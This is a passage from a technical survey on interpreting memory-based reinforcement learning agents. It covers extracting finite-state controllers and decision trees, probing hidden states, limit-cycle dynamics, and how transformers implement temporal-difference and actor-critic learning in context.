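where Sᵢ is the score of pixel i and f is the feature's value just before rounding. The final map averages the sizes of these scores over the features.

At the Pong decision point, the images from odd and even rounds are almost identical, but the ball starts in a very slightly different position, and the agent enters a different loop depending on which image it sees. The map highlights the ball and the tips of the paddles, so someone who saw only this map would probably conclude, incorrectly, that the agent was tracking the ball.

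Danesh and colleagues use pruning to test whether such a choice matters. At each decision point they remove one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and make the machine take the most used branch instead. If the machine still scores well, they leave the branch out. They compare the agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even, when a fixed route would work just as well.

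On all seven Atari games studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. The results were the same for agents trained with a different algorithm. In Ms. Pac-Man, one machine went from 34 decision points to none, and its score rose by 20 points.

These results are less damning than they sound because the games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions that worked once would always work. The researchers reply that a network need not learn such a sequence, and that most of their networks did respond to the screen, though the responses served no purpose. A pruned machine shows which observations the score depends on, but it may act differently from the agent, so the unpruned machine is a better guide to what the agent does.

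Observations mattered much more in three control tasks that involve chance. For CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, pruning left two decision points. The agent moves left until the pole's velocity crosses a threshold, then moves right until a combination of velocity and angle makes it switch back. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part arm upward by reversing its push at the right moments, as a child does on a swing. Pruning barely helped in Lunar Lander, where one machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points.

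The approach also worked poorly on Atari games with added randomness. Different runs shared few states, so the extracted machines were large and hard to analyse. The researchers suggest that either their method is inadequate or the networks really do store many separate action patterns.

### One tree for the action and one for the memory

A diagram with few nodes can still hide a lot of detail. In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) point out that each node of a Mealy machine comes with a table of actions, one row per observation, and another table for moving between nodes. The second table is often far longer, because it may list every pair of current and next observations. They replace each node's tables with two decision trees, one to choose the action and one to choose the next node.

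Their example is a mouse in a maze. A corridor runs along the top, with three passages leading down from it. Cheese lies at the bottom of the middle passage and traps at the bottom of the other two. The mouse starts in one of the passages and senses only which directions are open, so many places look the same to it. The researchers give each kind of place a colour:

| Colour | Open directions | Action in node 0 | Action in node 1 |
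|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (passage) | up, down | up | down |
| Cyan (right corner) | left, down | left | does not occur |
| Yellow (corridor) | left, right | left | right |
| Green (left corner) | right, down | switch to node 1 | right |
| White (above the cheese) | left, right, down | switch to node 1 | down |

In node 0, the mouse is finding out where it is. It climbs to the corridor and goes left until it sees green or white, each of which occurs in only one place. It then switches to node 1, goes right if necessary until it reaches white, and heads down to the cheese. When it sees blue, it goes up in node 0 and down in node 1, so no memoryless policy could copy this behavior.

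The actual tables are harder to read than this summary because they encode every observation as seven yes-or-no values: whether the mouse can move in each of the four directions, and whether it has entered the maze, hit a trap or reached the goal. The trees need only a few of these. Once the mouse is in the maze, the action tree for node 0 can test whether the mouse can go left, and output "left" if it can and "up" if not. The memory tree switches to node 1 if the next place is open both to the right and downward. None of the trees tests whether the mouse can go up, so a reader can see immediately that this value doesn't affect the controller's decisions.

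The algorithm treats each table as training data. It uses entropy to pick the test that best separates rows with different answers. It then splits the table on that test and does the same to both parts until every leaf has a single answer, so the trees reproduce the controller's choices exactly. Ordinary tree learning stops earlier to avoid fitting noise.

On 11 tasks, the tables for changing memory node had, on average, 13.5 times as many rows as the trees had nodes. For the action tables, the ratio was 1.7. On a second set of 29 tasks, the ratios were 5.5 and 1.7. Three of those 29 controllers have only one memory node, so they have no node changes to explain. Without them, the 5.5 falls to about 3.8.

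The averages also hide some poor results. In one task, the trees have 740 nodes, while the action tables have only 627 rows. In another, the trees reduce 176,714 rows to 19,551 nodes, which is still far more than anyone would read.

### From rules to "going in circles"

The best example of what the trees leave out is a rover that must cross a slippery 6 × 6 grid without running out of fuel. The trees reduce the controller's action tables from 50 rows to 39 nodes and its memory tables from 555 rows to 45 nodes. Azeem and colleagues could read the rules for the controller's first node from its trees. The rover goes one step south, one step east, north until it meets a wall, then west until it meets a wall, and refuels whenever it can. The controller changes node after the rover refuels at a second station in cell (3, 3).

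These sentences describe the node completely and correctly, but the researchers say they aren't an intuitive explanation. Someone had to notice from the sequence of moves that the rover was going in circles, which was possible with the trees but not with the tables.

Even "going in circles" doesn't explain why the rover moves this way. The rover starts at (1, 1), where there is fuel, and one step south and one step east would take it only to (2, 2). It reaches the second station if it slips on both moves and travels two cells each time. Circling lets it keep trying until both slips happen, and each failed attempt ends back at the fuel. The trees contain no goals or probabilities, so a reader needs the map and the rules of the task to work this out.

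In another case study, a robot can sense only whether it has hit an obstacle or found the exit. Its controller moves it south once, west three times, south three times, then east until it reaches the exit. Each memory node has a single action, so the trees are almost trivial. The order of the nodes explains the behavior, and it amounts to counting steps.

The controller from the last case study, on treating heart disease, was the least readable. It first orders an electrocardiogram, then chooses between medication and further tests. At later nodes, where the solver had stopped exploring, it chooses randomly among treatments. The researchers say doctors would need to interpret these parts.

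### Trees that carry memory from the start

Another option is to train a readable policy directly from recorded behaviour, with no network to extract it from. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, do this for doctors' decisions in medical records. Their tree receives the patient's latest observations z and a history vector h. At each inner node, the probability of branching right is

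σ(b + w · h + v · z)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and b, w and v are learned. The leaf with the highest probability supplies the predicted action, the history vector for the next visit and a forecast of the patient's next observations.

Training starts with a very small tree. The algorithm splits a leaf in two, trains the new parameters, and keeps the split if predictions on held-out patients improve. When no further split helps, it retrains the whole tree and cuts branches that patients rarely reach.

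To make each node readable, the researchers simplify it in two steps. The history is fixed at any given visit, so they fold its contribution into the constant, b′ = b + w · h. They then keep only the observation with the largest weight, which gives a test such as zᵢ > −b′ ÷ vᵢ (with the inequality reversed if vᵢ is negative). The result is an ordinary decision tree for each visit, with thresholds that depend on the patient's past. This simplification lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 74.7% on one dataset and from 79.9% to 75.9% on another.

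In the basic version, each leaf outputs a fixed history vector, so the memory can take only as many values as the tree has leaves. One could redraw the policy as a finite-state controller with a node for each leaf. Pace and colleagues do not do this, and clinicians who saw the trees commented that the history vector was still hard to interpret.

One dataset followed 1,625 people in an Alzheimer's study, and the task was to predict whether the doctor would order a brain scan. The learned policy orders scans while a patient's symptoms are ambiguous and stops once the diagnosis is clear, which agrees with published guidelines. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the policy scored 0.62, a recurrent network 0.59, and a tree without memory 0.53. For antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care, they scored 0.68, 0.67, and 0.50 respectively.

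So the tree matches the network, but neither predicts these doctors well. That matters for one proposed use, flagging unusual decisions. In 8.4% of visits, the tree assigned a probability of at least 90% to a scan that the doctor did not order. Some of these may be oversights, as the researchers suggest, but in others the doctor may have known something that isn't in the records.

Five practising clinicians in the UK rated how well they could understand each policy. The memoryless tree got 9.3 out of 10, POETREE 8.3, a method based on beliefs about the disease 7.3, and the recurrent network, shown as rows of raw numbers, 0.3. The researchers acknowledge that five people are too few for a reliable result. The memoryless tree got the highest rating even though it predicts little better than chance, so the ratings reflect how clear a policy looks more than how much it explains.

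### A tree of likely futures

The trees so far describe a whole policy. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, instead show what an agent is likely to do from its present situation. Each node in their tree is an action, and each path down the tree is a possible course of events:

1. Start many simulated copies of the present situation and apply the agent's chosen action to all of them.
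2. Advance each copy by one step. Because of chance, the copies end up in different states.
3. Ask the agent what it would do in each state, and make a node for the most common action.
4. Assign the remaining copies to the node whose action costs them least, by the agent's own estimate of future reward. If the total cost is too high, add a node for the next most common action and reassign, up to a set limit.
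5. Repeat from each node that has enough copies, down to a maximum depth.

Each node also shows its probability, its estimated value and the typical state in which it occurs. For a partially observable task, each copy has its own belief state. With a recurrent agent, each copy would presumably also need a hidden vector. The past then affects the whole tree through the tree's starting point, but readers cannot tell from it which past event made the difference.

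One test used an agent that decides the order in which cities start vaccination during an epidemic. The tree showed that the agent prioritized cities with many people still susceptible over those with the most infections. The agent's performance fell by 1.6% when the researchers made it follow the tree, and by 23% when they used LIME instead, a common method that fits a simple linear model to the agent's responses around one input.

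That comparison gives the trees an advantage, because at each step the tree only narrows the list of permitted actions and the original agent picks from it, whereas the LIME model has to choose by itself. In a simpler grid task, the loss grew from 1.3% with a maximum depth of three to 4.4% with a maximum depth of ten. Mern and colleagues describe the trees as easy for humans to interpret but do not report testing this with people.

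### Does a smaller tree explain more?

Azeem and colleagues use the number of nodes in a tree, which is easy to count, as a proxy for how easy the tree is to understand, though they doubt that this is enough for policies with memory. The tool in *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) starts from an optimal controller, looks for a small tree that performs almost as well, and verifies the result with a model checker. For a robot on a hillside, an exact tree had 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduced it to 21, and allowing the success probability to drop by up to 0.001 reduced it to five. Under the five-node tree, the robot goes up to the edge, right to the edge, then down.

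With an allowance of 0.01, nearly half of their test problems needed only one node, so always preferring the same action is almost optimal in those problems. This is useful to know about the task, but the original controller may act quite differently in many states, and a one-node tree cannot explain why. As with pruning in Atari, the small tree preserves the score but not the original controller's choices, so its size is informative only if its fidelity is reported too. Kinská and colleagues also note that a tree with complicated tests can be hard to follow however few nodes it has.

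Experiments with people give some support for using size as a measure of readability. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people took longer to work out a model's output by hand when the calculation had more operations. They needed much less time to say how the output would change if an input changed. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants worked faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a neural network, and rated both as more usable and interpretable.

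Those experiments did not involve memory. Someone following a controller has to go through two trees at every step and keep track of the controller's current node, so the number of operations grows with the length of the run. The step-counting robot's trees have only 18 nodes in total, yet a reader must trace a whole run to discover that the robot is counting. The number of tests along a typical run is probably a better guide to the reader's effort than the number of nodes in the trees, but it still doesn't measure understanding. Only the five clinicians judged any of these policies with memory, and they rated their own understanding without having to demonstrate it.

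Earlier user studies suggest how to fill this gap. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) gave participants the same prediction tasks with and without an explanation. *STL* (2023) asked 62 adults whether a robot's formal specification would always win a game of capture the flag. For a controller with memory, the questions would have to include the same observation after different histories. For example, participants could predict which way the mouse will go from a yellow cell after coming from the cyan corner, and again after coming from the green one.

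## What a hidden state represents

Minimizing an extracted controller discards everything in the hidden vector that the behavior doesn't require. Researchers can instead leave the network as it is and study what the vector encodes. In the T-maze, they might test whether they can still recover the signal from the vector at the twentieth corridor cell.

### Training a probe

The usual tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the standard linear form:

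ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden vector, W and b are learned, and g turns the result into a prediction. For an agent, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the agent many times and save its hidden vector at every step.
2. Label each vector with the fact of interest, which the simulator knows even if the agent can't observe it.
3. Fit W and b on some of the runs, without changing the agent.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the other runs.

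*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes LSTM agents trained to reach a given point in simulated houses while sensing only their own movement. The agents succeeded in 95% of runs in unfamiliar houses. They had no collision sensor, yet a linear probe on the hidden vector was 98% accurate at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe using only ten of the vector's 3,072 numbers reached 96%.

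A probe may be accurate for reasons other than what the agent learned, so researchers compare it with controls. Comparing it with a probe trained only on the current observation shows how much the memory adds. Another control, which *Excess Separability* (2026) attributes to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does about as well on those, it is probably memorising its examples.

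A further control is to run the probe on the same network before training. This matters in a T-maze with no randomness, where every "left" run produces exactly the same vector at the twentieth cell and every "right" run produces another. A probe can separate two distinct points however close they are, so it will score 100% unless the network has lost the signal completely. An untrained network might well score 100% too.

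In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to predict rewards that followed an odor, as in earlier experiments with mice. They then fitted a linear map from the hidden vectors to the correct belief over 25 states. When some rewards were missing, the map explained 67% of the variance in the beliefs for trained networks and 41% for untrained ones, so over half of the apparent success required no learning.

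When a linear probe fails to find a fact in the hidden state, the result is also hard to interpret, because the fact may be present in a form that a linear probe can't decode. A more powerful probe could decode it, but might also compute the fact itself from other information in the vector.

### Present or used

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and never used again. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates this with recurrent networks that read sentences. Probes recovered properties that the networks did not need for their task, including one that the researchers had distributed in the data as random noise.

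Language models can show the same gap. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe recovered an accurate belief from one model's activations, but replacing those activations did not change the model's predictions as expected.

### How much of the belief is there

A probe usually asks about one fact at a time. Lambrechts and colleagues instead measured how much a hidden vector h reveals about the whole belief state b, using mutual information:

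I(h; b) = 𝔼[log (p(h, b) ÷ (p(h) p(b)))]

This is zero if the two are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. The probabilities of hidden vectors are unknown, so the researchers trained a second network, T, to score pairs of vectors and beliefs. Genuine pairs come from the same moment in a run, while mixed pairs combine a vector from one moment with a belief from another. For any T,

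I(h; b) ≥ 𝔼[T(h, b)] over genuine pairs − log 𝔼[exp T(h, b)] over mixed pairs

The estimate comes from training T to maximize the right side. Because the right side is a lower bound, a low estimate can also mean that T missed a connection.

The researchers used T-mazes with corridors of 50 and 100 cells, and one in which the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In another task, Mountain Hike, the agent heads for a summit but senses only its own altitude, with some noise. A harder version also hides which way the agent is facing. In Mountain Hike, the researchers approximated the belief with a set of sampled states.

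They trained five types of recurrent network, four times each. In every environment, the estimated information rose with the agent's return, its total discounted reward. The correlation was 0.82 in the 50-cell maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the others. On the harder mountain task, return rose steeply as the estimate increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

Part of this increase could be an artefact, because a better agent visits different places and so has different beliefs to encode. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on histories from other policies, including one that acted completely at random. The information still rose with training, even though random actions don't depend on training. It was lower on the noisier histories, so a network's memory may be less accurate in situations it rarely meets.

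In the tests with irrelevant quantities, the agent's memory kept gaining information about the maze and losing information about those quantities long after the agent had begun to play optimally. Two networks can therefore behave identically while storing different information.

In the 50-cell maze, the full belief contains 6.67 bits, one for the signal and 5.67 for the agent's position. The turn requires only the signal's one bit, but no network with an estimate below 5 bits achieved the maximum return. A network that tracked its position perfectly but no longer stored the signal would have 5.67 bits and still guess at the junction. A probe for the signal is therefore more useful for explaining the turn than the total number of bits.

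A network may not need the full belief. Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two hidden units learned to predict reward accurately, though their vectors resembled the beliefs much less. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a controller for continuous movement needs only the value gradient, which is how much the expected future cost would change if the true state shifted slightly. However, most networks they trained on reward alone showed no sign of this gradient beyond what a linear readout of the state already gave. Nearly all did once the researchers added it as a training target.

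### Loops in memory

A list of beliefs, one for each step, leaves out how the memory moves between them and what happens when something disturbs it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, study this movement by treating the policy and its environment as one system. Its joint state combines the environment's state s with the hidden vector h:

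xₜ = (sₜ, hₜ),  xₜ₊₁ = Φ(xₜ)

The function Φ covers both ordinary steps and resets. In the experiments, an agent makes several attempts at the same maze or game level. Each reset returns the agent to the start but does not change its hidden vector. A limit cycle is a closed loop of joint states, where xₜ₊ₚ = xₜ for some period p, and the system returns to this loop after a small disturbance.

Suppose a T-maze agent repeats the maze with the same signal and keeps its memory between runs. Once its hidden state settles into a repeating loop, each run starts with the same hidden vector as the last. The agent would have one loop for the "left" signal and another for "right".

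The researchers trained agents on 10 × 10 mazes, where an agent sees only the 3 × 3 area around it, and on arcade-style games such as CoinRun, Heist and Jumper. They used three types of recurrent network and two training methods. Once the agents had settled, their hidden vectors traced closed loops in all of these settings.

To test stability, the researchers ran pairs of copies that differed by a tiny disturbance and measured the distance δ between them over K steps. The average rate of change is roughly

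λ ≈ (1 ÷ K) log(δₜ₊ₖ ÷ δₜ)

where the subscript t + k marks the end of the K steps. Over 1,000 steps, λ was consistently negative for trained networks, which means that the copies came back together. It was positive for networks with random weights. In two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, some agents took much longer to recover. Li and colleagues suggest that moving enemies and prey keep these agents reacting, so their behavior seldom repeats.

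A loop alone proves little, because a network that repeatedly receives the same inputs often settles into a repeating response. The researchers therefore recorded one cycle of observations and replayed it repeatedly to the network, starting from each of 100,000 random hidden vectors. Many vectors settled into loops, but most of these produced the wrong actions. In the real maze, those actions would have led to different observations and broken the loop. The researchers kept only loops that reproduced the recorded actions and closed almost exactly.

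They then compared 20,000 loops per setting with the paths the agents took. They turned each path into a map that fades with distance from the path, and measured how much two paths differed by comparing their maps. Distances between loops correlated with distances between paths at 0.95 for one type of network in the mazes, and at 0.85 and 0.75 for two types in Jumper. Similar routes therefore have loops that are close together. This comparison reduces each loop to its centre, so it shows that a loop's location reflects behavior but provides little evidence about the loop's shape. The evidence on shape comes mostly from plots, in which the loops differ between tasks and look similar for different networks on the same level.

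In the repeated T-maze, the loop would explain why a small disturbance halfway down the corridor doesn't make the agent turn right, since the hidden vector drifts back to the "left" loop. A list of beliefs can't explain this, because it would only contain "left" at every cell. A large enough disturbance might move the vector to the other loop, but the stability tests used small disturbances and don't show how large it would have to be.

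Hennig and colleagues also found that how the hidden state changes over time is more informative than what can be decoded from it. In every trained network, the state took longer to settle after an odor than after a reward, as the correct beliefs do. This difference distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably than decoding did. Li and colleagues studied only repeating tasks, and say that memory may be organised differently in other tasks.

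### Agents that expose their beliefs

Designers can also build an agent around a memory that people can read. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proposes this for RWKV, a recurrent architecture with a memory of fixed size. The policy receives only two summaries of that memory, μ for what the agent believes and Σ for how uncertain it is:

π(aₜ | μₜ, Σₜ)

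Xiao tested a small stand-in for RWKV on a guessing game. Each run has a hidden label, −1 or +1, and every observation is the label plus random noise. The noise level σ is also hidden and varies between runs, from 0.3 to 1.2. The agent can wait, which reduces its reward by 0.05, or guess, which adds 1 if correct and subtracts 1 if wrong.

If the agent knew σ and considered both labels equally likely, one observation x would give the belief

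P(+1 | x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2x ÷ σ²))

An observation of 0.5 makes +1 almost certain when σ is 0.3, but only 67% likely when σ is 1.2. The agent therefore benefits from remembering how noisy the run has been.

| Policy's input | Average return | Return in the noisiest training conditions | Return with more noise than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 0.909 | 0.809 | 0.630 |
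| Ordinary memory summary | 0.924 | 0.820 | 0.643 |
| Belief and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.822 | 0.650 |

The constraint lowers performance by 0.005 on average and raises it by 0.007 under extra noise. Both differences are smaller than the variation across the three training runs. The policy without memory does nearly as well as the others, so the game is a weak test of how much the constraint would reduce performance when memory matters.

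The labels "belief" and "uncertainty" are fair here because the model computes the quantities they name from a running mean and a running measure of spread. If a larger network learned its own μ and Σ, they might drift from the correct belief. Xiao tried training μ and Σ to match that belief, but the return under extra noise fell to 0.634.

*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) starts with an explicit belief in the form of a weighted set of possible states, then compresses it into a vector for the policy. People can inspect the set, but it is harder to tell which information from it the policy uses.

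### Comparing the agent's plan with a person's

Users often want to know why the agent didn't do something else, and a table of probabilities rarely tells them. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) presents a method that lets the user propose a path and compares its expected results with the agent's.

In their example, a robot with a limited battery searches a grid for a missing person. It gets noisy readings when it is within one cell of the person. The researchers define a set of features φ, such as finding the person or visiting a cell of interest, and compute for each plan

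μ = 𝔼[Σₜ γᵗ φ(bₜ, aₜ)]

This is the expected number of times each feature occurs, averaged over the belief, with later events discounted by γ. The expected reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its feature's reward.

In one run, finding the person is worth 500 and visiting the cell of interest is worth 3. The robot finds the person in a far corner. The user, who now knows the location, asks why the robot didn't go straight to the cell of interest and then to the corner. That path would have earned 334 instead of 270.

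| Plan | Cell of interest | Person found | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.036 | 0.731 | about 366 |
| User's path | 0.684 | 0.296 | about 150 |

At the start, the robot assigned equal probability to every cell. The user's path is much worse on average over those possibilities, so the explanation is that it looks better only in hindsight.

Discounting makes the numbers lower than the actual probabilities, so describing them in words requires care. They are consistent with a 5 × 5 grid and a discount of 0.95 per step. The user's path covers 9 of the 25 cells, so it would find the person 36% of the time, although the discounted figure is 29.6%.

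The comparison must also start from the agent's belief at the time of the decision being explained. Ignoring discounting, a plan in the T-maze to go forward and then right earns 1.95 on average if the signal is still unknown. At the junction, after a left signal, turning right earns −0.1, and someone who asks about the turn needs this second figure.

Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the user's path as fixed, whereas a real rescuer would change course after a promising reading. Part of the robot's advantage may therefore come from being allowed to react. They also wrote the sample explanations by hand and did not test them on users.

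Their planner has an explicit belief and a full model of the task. A researcher with a recurrent network and a simulator could still run both plans and compare the outcomes. But to say that the network chose its path because of a belief that the person might be elsewhere, the researcher would have to decode that belief and show that it influenced the action.

### Changing what the network believes

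The most direct evidence comes from changing the decoded belief inside the network and checking whether the action changes as predicted. Suppose a linear probe in the T-maze computes w · h + b, which is positive for "left" and negative for "right". The edit

h′ = h − 2(w · h + b) w ÷ ‖w‖²

reverses the sign of the score and changes nothing at right angles to w. If the network uses this information, the agent should keep walking forward and then turn the other way. A random edit of the same size should not have this effect.

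If the agent still turns left, the network may not use the signal, or it may store a second copy of it that the probe missed. A stable loop could also have pulled the vector back before the agent reached the junction.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's memory has three layers, each with a position for every square of the board. For each square, linear probes predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next enter it, and which way the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted far better from the agent's memory than from the board alone.

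The researchers then built levels with a short and a long solution. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted it as a success when the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
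|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did much better than random vectors, but random vectors worked surprisingly often and their success varied widely between draws, so the results would be hard to judge without this control. The researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, which also kept the network from reversing it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later reads the same kind of plan directly from parts of the network, without a probe.

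This is strong evidence that the decoded content drives the agent's actions. But a Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so the content is a plan and not a belief about something hidden.

Wijmans and colleagues studied agents whose surroundings are hidden from them. They took an agent's memory at the end of a journey through a house and gave it to a second agent at the start of the same journey. On a measure where the shortest path scores 100, the second agent scored 85.0 and the first 62.9. A second agent that started with a blank memory scored about 13 points lower than one given the memory, so the memory accounts for roughly 13 of the 22 points between the first and second agents. Because the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories, the result shows that the memory contains useful information about the house, but not that the first agent relied on it.

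Li and colleagues tested how an agent's hidden vector affects its route through a maze. An agent normally took about 250 steps to settle on a route, but only about 50 when they started it with the hidden vector of an agent that had already settled. It still took about 50 steps when they randomised everything in the vector except the directions that correlated most with the path, but about 250 when they randomised only those directions.

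The agent therefore uses those directions to find its way through a maze it can only partly see. The test measured how quickly the agent settled, but not whether a different memory leads to a different choice. A stricter test would insert the memory of another route through the same maze and check whether the agent takes that route.

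## Agents that learn within their context

The maze agents at the end of the previous section took about 250 steps to settle on a route. Their weights stayed fixed, so the improvement came entirely from what they carried in memory. A transformer can improve in the same way as its context fills with actions and rewards from a new task, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. The transformer can do more than recall solutions from training. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) cites an experiment by Laskin and others in which the agent improved as its context grew, even though the best choices in the test tasks were the opposite of those in training.

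### A bandit with two arms

Take a gambling machine with two arms. One arm pays out with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, and at the start either is equally likely to be the good one. Each payout from arm A multiplies the odds that A is the good arm by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each failure divides them by 4. For arm B it is the other way round. Let k be the number of results that favour A minus the number that favour B. Then

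P(A is the good arm) = 4ᵏ ÷ (1 + 4ᵏ)

The two arms are equally informative, so the agent has no reason to explore, and its best rule is to pull whichever arm is more likely to be good. Suppose it follows this rule and breaks ties by pulling A.

| Pull | First run | P(A is good) afterwards | Second run | P(A is good) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pays | 0.80 | A fails | 0.20 |
| 2 | A pays | 0.94 | B fails | 0.50 |
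| 3 | A fails | 0.80 | A fails | 0.20 |
| 4 | pulls A | | pulls B | |

In both runs, the agent chooses A on its third pull and gets nothing. It then chooses A again in the first run but switches to B in the second.

A snapshot of the policy at the fourth pull of the first run would be "pull A", which stops being correct after two more failures. A copy made from the end of a long run would be worse, because it would always pull the arm that was good on that machine, and on the next machine that arm is good only half the time. A finite-state controller would need a new node for every value of k, as it did for every level of nested parentheses, even though the rule itself can be stated in one sentence.

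So the thing to explain is the learning procedure. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, divide such a procedure into a state s, an update U and a decision rule G:

aₜ ~ G(sₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, aₜ, xₜ)

where xₜ is whatever the environment returns after action aₜ. For the bandit, s is k, U adds or subtracts 1, and G looks at the sign of k. With a trained transformer, nobody knows the three parts in advance.

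### Temporal-difference learning inside a transformer

The most complete account of such a procedure concerns prediction. An agent follows a fixed policy, and the task is to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning describes each state s by a list of features φ(s) and estimates its value as w · φ(s), where w is a list of learned weights. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes an error and corrects the weights:

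δ = r + γ w · φ(s′) − w · φ(s)

w ← w + α δ φ(s)

Here γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the correction. If the estimate is 2 for the current state and 3 for the next, with no reward and γ = 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so the estimate for the current state should rise.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer can make these corrections while its own weights stay fixed. The context has one column for each of n past steps, containing the features of the state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. A final column contains the features of the state q whose value the network should estimate. The proof uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the operation that normally turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. It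 works as follows:

1. The last number in each past column starts as the reward. This is also the TD error δ if all value estimates are zero.
2. The first layer compares q with every past state and adjusts the estimate for q, with similar states counting most: v(q) ← v(q) + (α ÷ n) Σᵢ δᵢ φᵢ · φ(q).
3. The same layer brings the error in every past column up to date: δⱼ ← δⱼ − (α ÷ n) Σᵢ δᵢ φᵢ · (φⱼ − γφⱼ₊₁).
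4. The next layer repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new errors.

Each layer therefore performs one TD update on the whole context, so a 15-layer network performs 15. The network uses the reward slots as a workspace. No column ever contains w, so someone looking for the learner's weights inside the network would not find them stored explicitly.

Wang and colleagues then trained a three-layer network on 4,000 small random tasks, with accurate value estimates as the only goal. Averaged over 30 training runs, the learned weights closely matched the constructed ones, apart from scaling. The same architecture can also implement a rival method, residual gradient, but training led to TD. This happened only when the tasks were varied enough, and not when every task had the same transitions or the same features.

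Wang, Chandra and Zhang tested whether the network had learned TD only because they used TD to train it. They trained networks with Monte Carlo estimates instead, which use the total reward that actually followed and involve no TD errors, and these networks ended up with the same TD weights. They also prove that these weights minimise the training loss as the number of layers grows without limit. Other weights may minimise it too, and the proof does not show that training must reach the TD weights.

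*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction to softmax attention, which real language models use. Each layer now averages the TD errors, weighted by how similar the states are. The guarantee that the estimates converge requires more than (1 + γ) ÷ 2 of the attention weight to fall on past visits to exactly the same state. With γ = 0.9, that is over 95%, which is hard to meet for a model that reads text, where hardly any situation recurs exactly.

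### SARSA and actor-critic

Predicting reward is only half of reinforcement learning, because an agent also has to choose better actions. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, cover two methods that do both. SARSA estimates a value for each pair of state and action, using the error

δ = r + γ w · φ(s′, a′) − w · φ(s, a)

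where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The agent then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic keeps two sets of weights. The critic estimates the value of states by TD, and the actor makes an action more likely if a positive error followed it and less likely if a negative one did.

Liang and Lai prove that one layer of linear attention can carry out either update exactly. The context contains the recent steps and the current weights w, and the layer outputs the new weights. An ordinary program outside the transformer uses the new weights to choose the next actions, then puts the results into the next context. In the terms above, the transformer supplies U, and G is a few lines of ordinary code.

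They also prove that if the network starts close enough to the right weights and the training tasks are sufficiently varied, an idealised form of gradient descent converges to those weights exponentially fast. In their experiments, with 5,000 random tasks of nine states and four actions, the learned weights matched the theory almost perfectly, even though the relevant weights started from small random values. On 100 new tasks, the network's returns closely tracked those of the real algorithms.

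This is a stronger statement about training than the one for TD, but the task was much easier to learn. Liang and Lai gave the network the correct SARSA or actor-critic update as its target at every step, so it would be surprising if it had learned anything else. Wang and colleagues trained their network only to predict well, and it learned TD without ever seeing a TD update of the kind it performs. Nobody in this line of work has shown that a transformer trained only to earn reward learns SARSA.

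The actor-critic result also depends on the context already containing, for each past action, the direction in which to change the actor's weights. When Liang and Lai replaced these directions with the raw features, the network no longer recovered the exact update. A version with a single softmax attention head also fell short of the algorithm it was copying.

### Results stored in memory tokens

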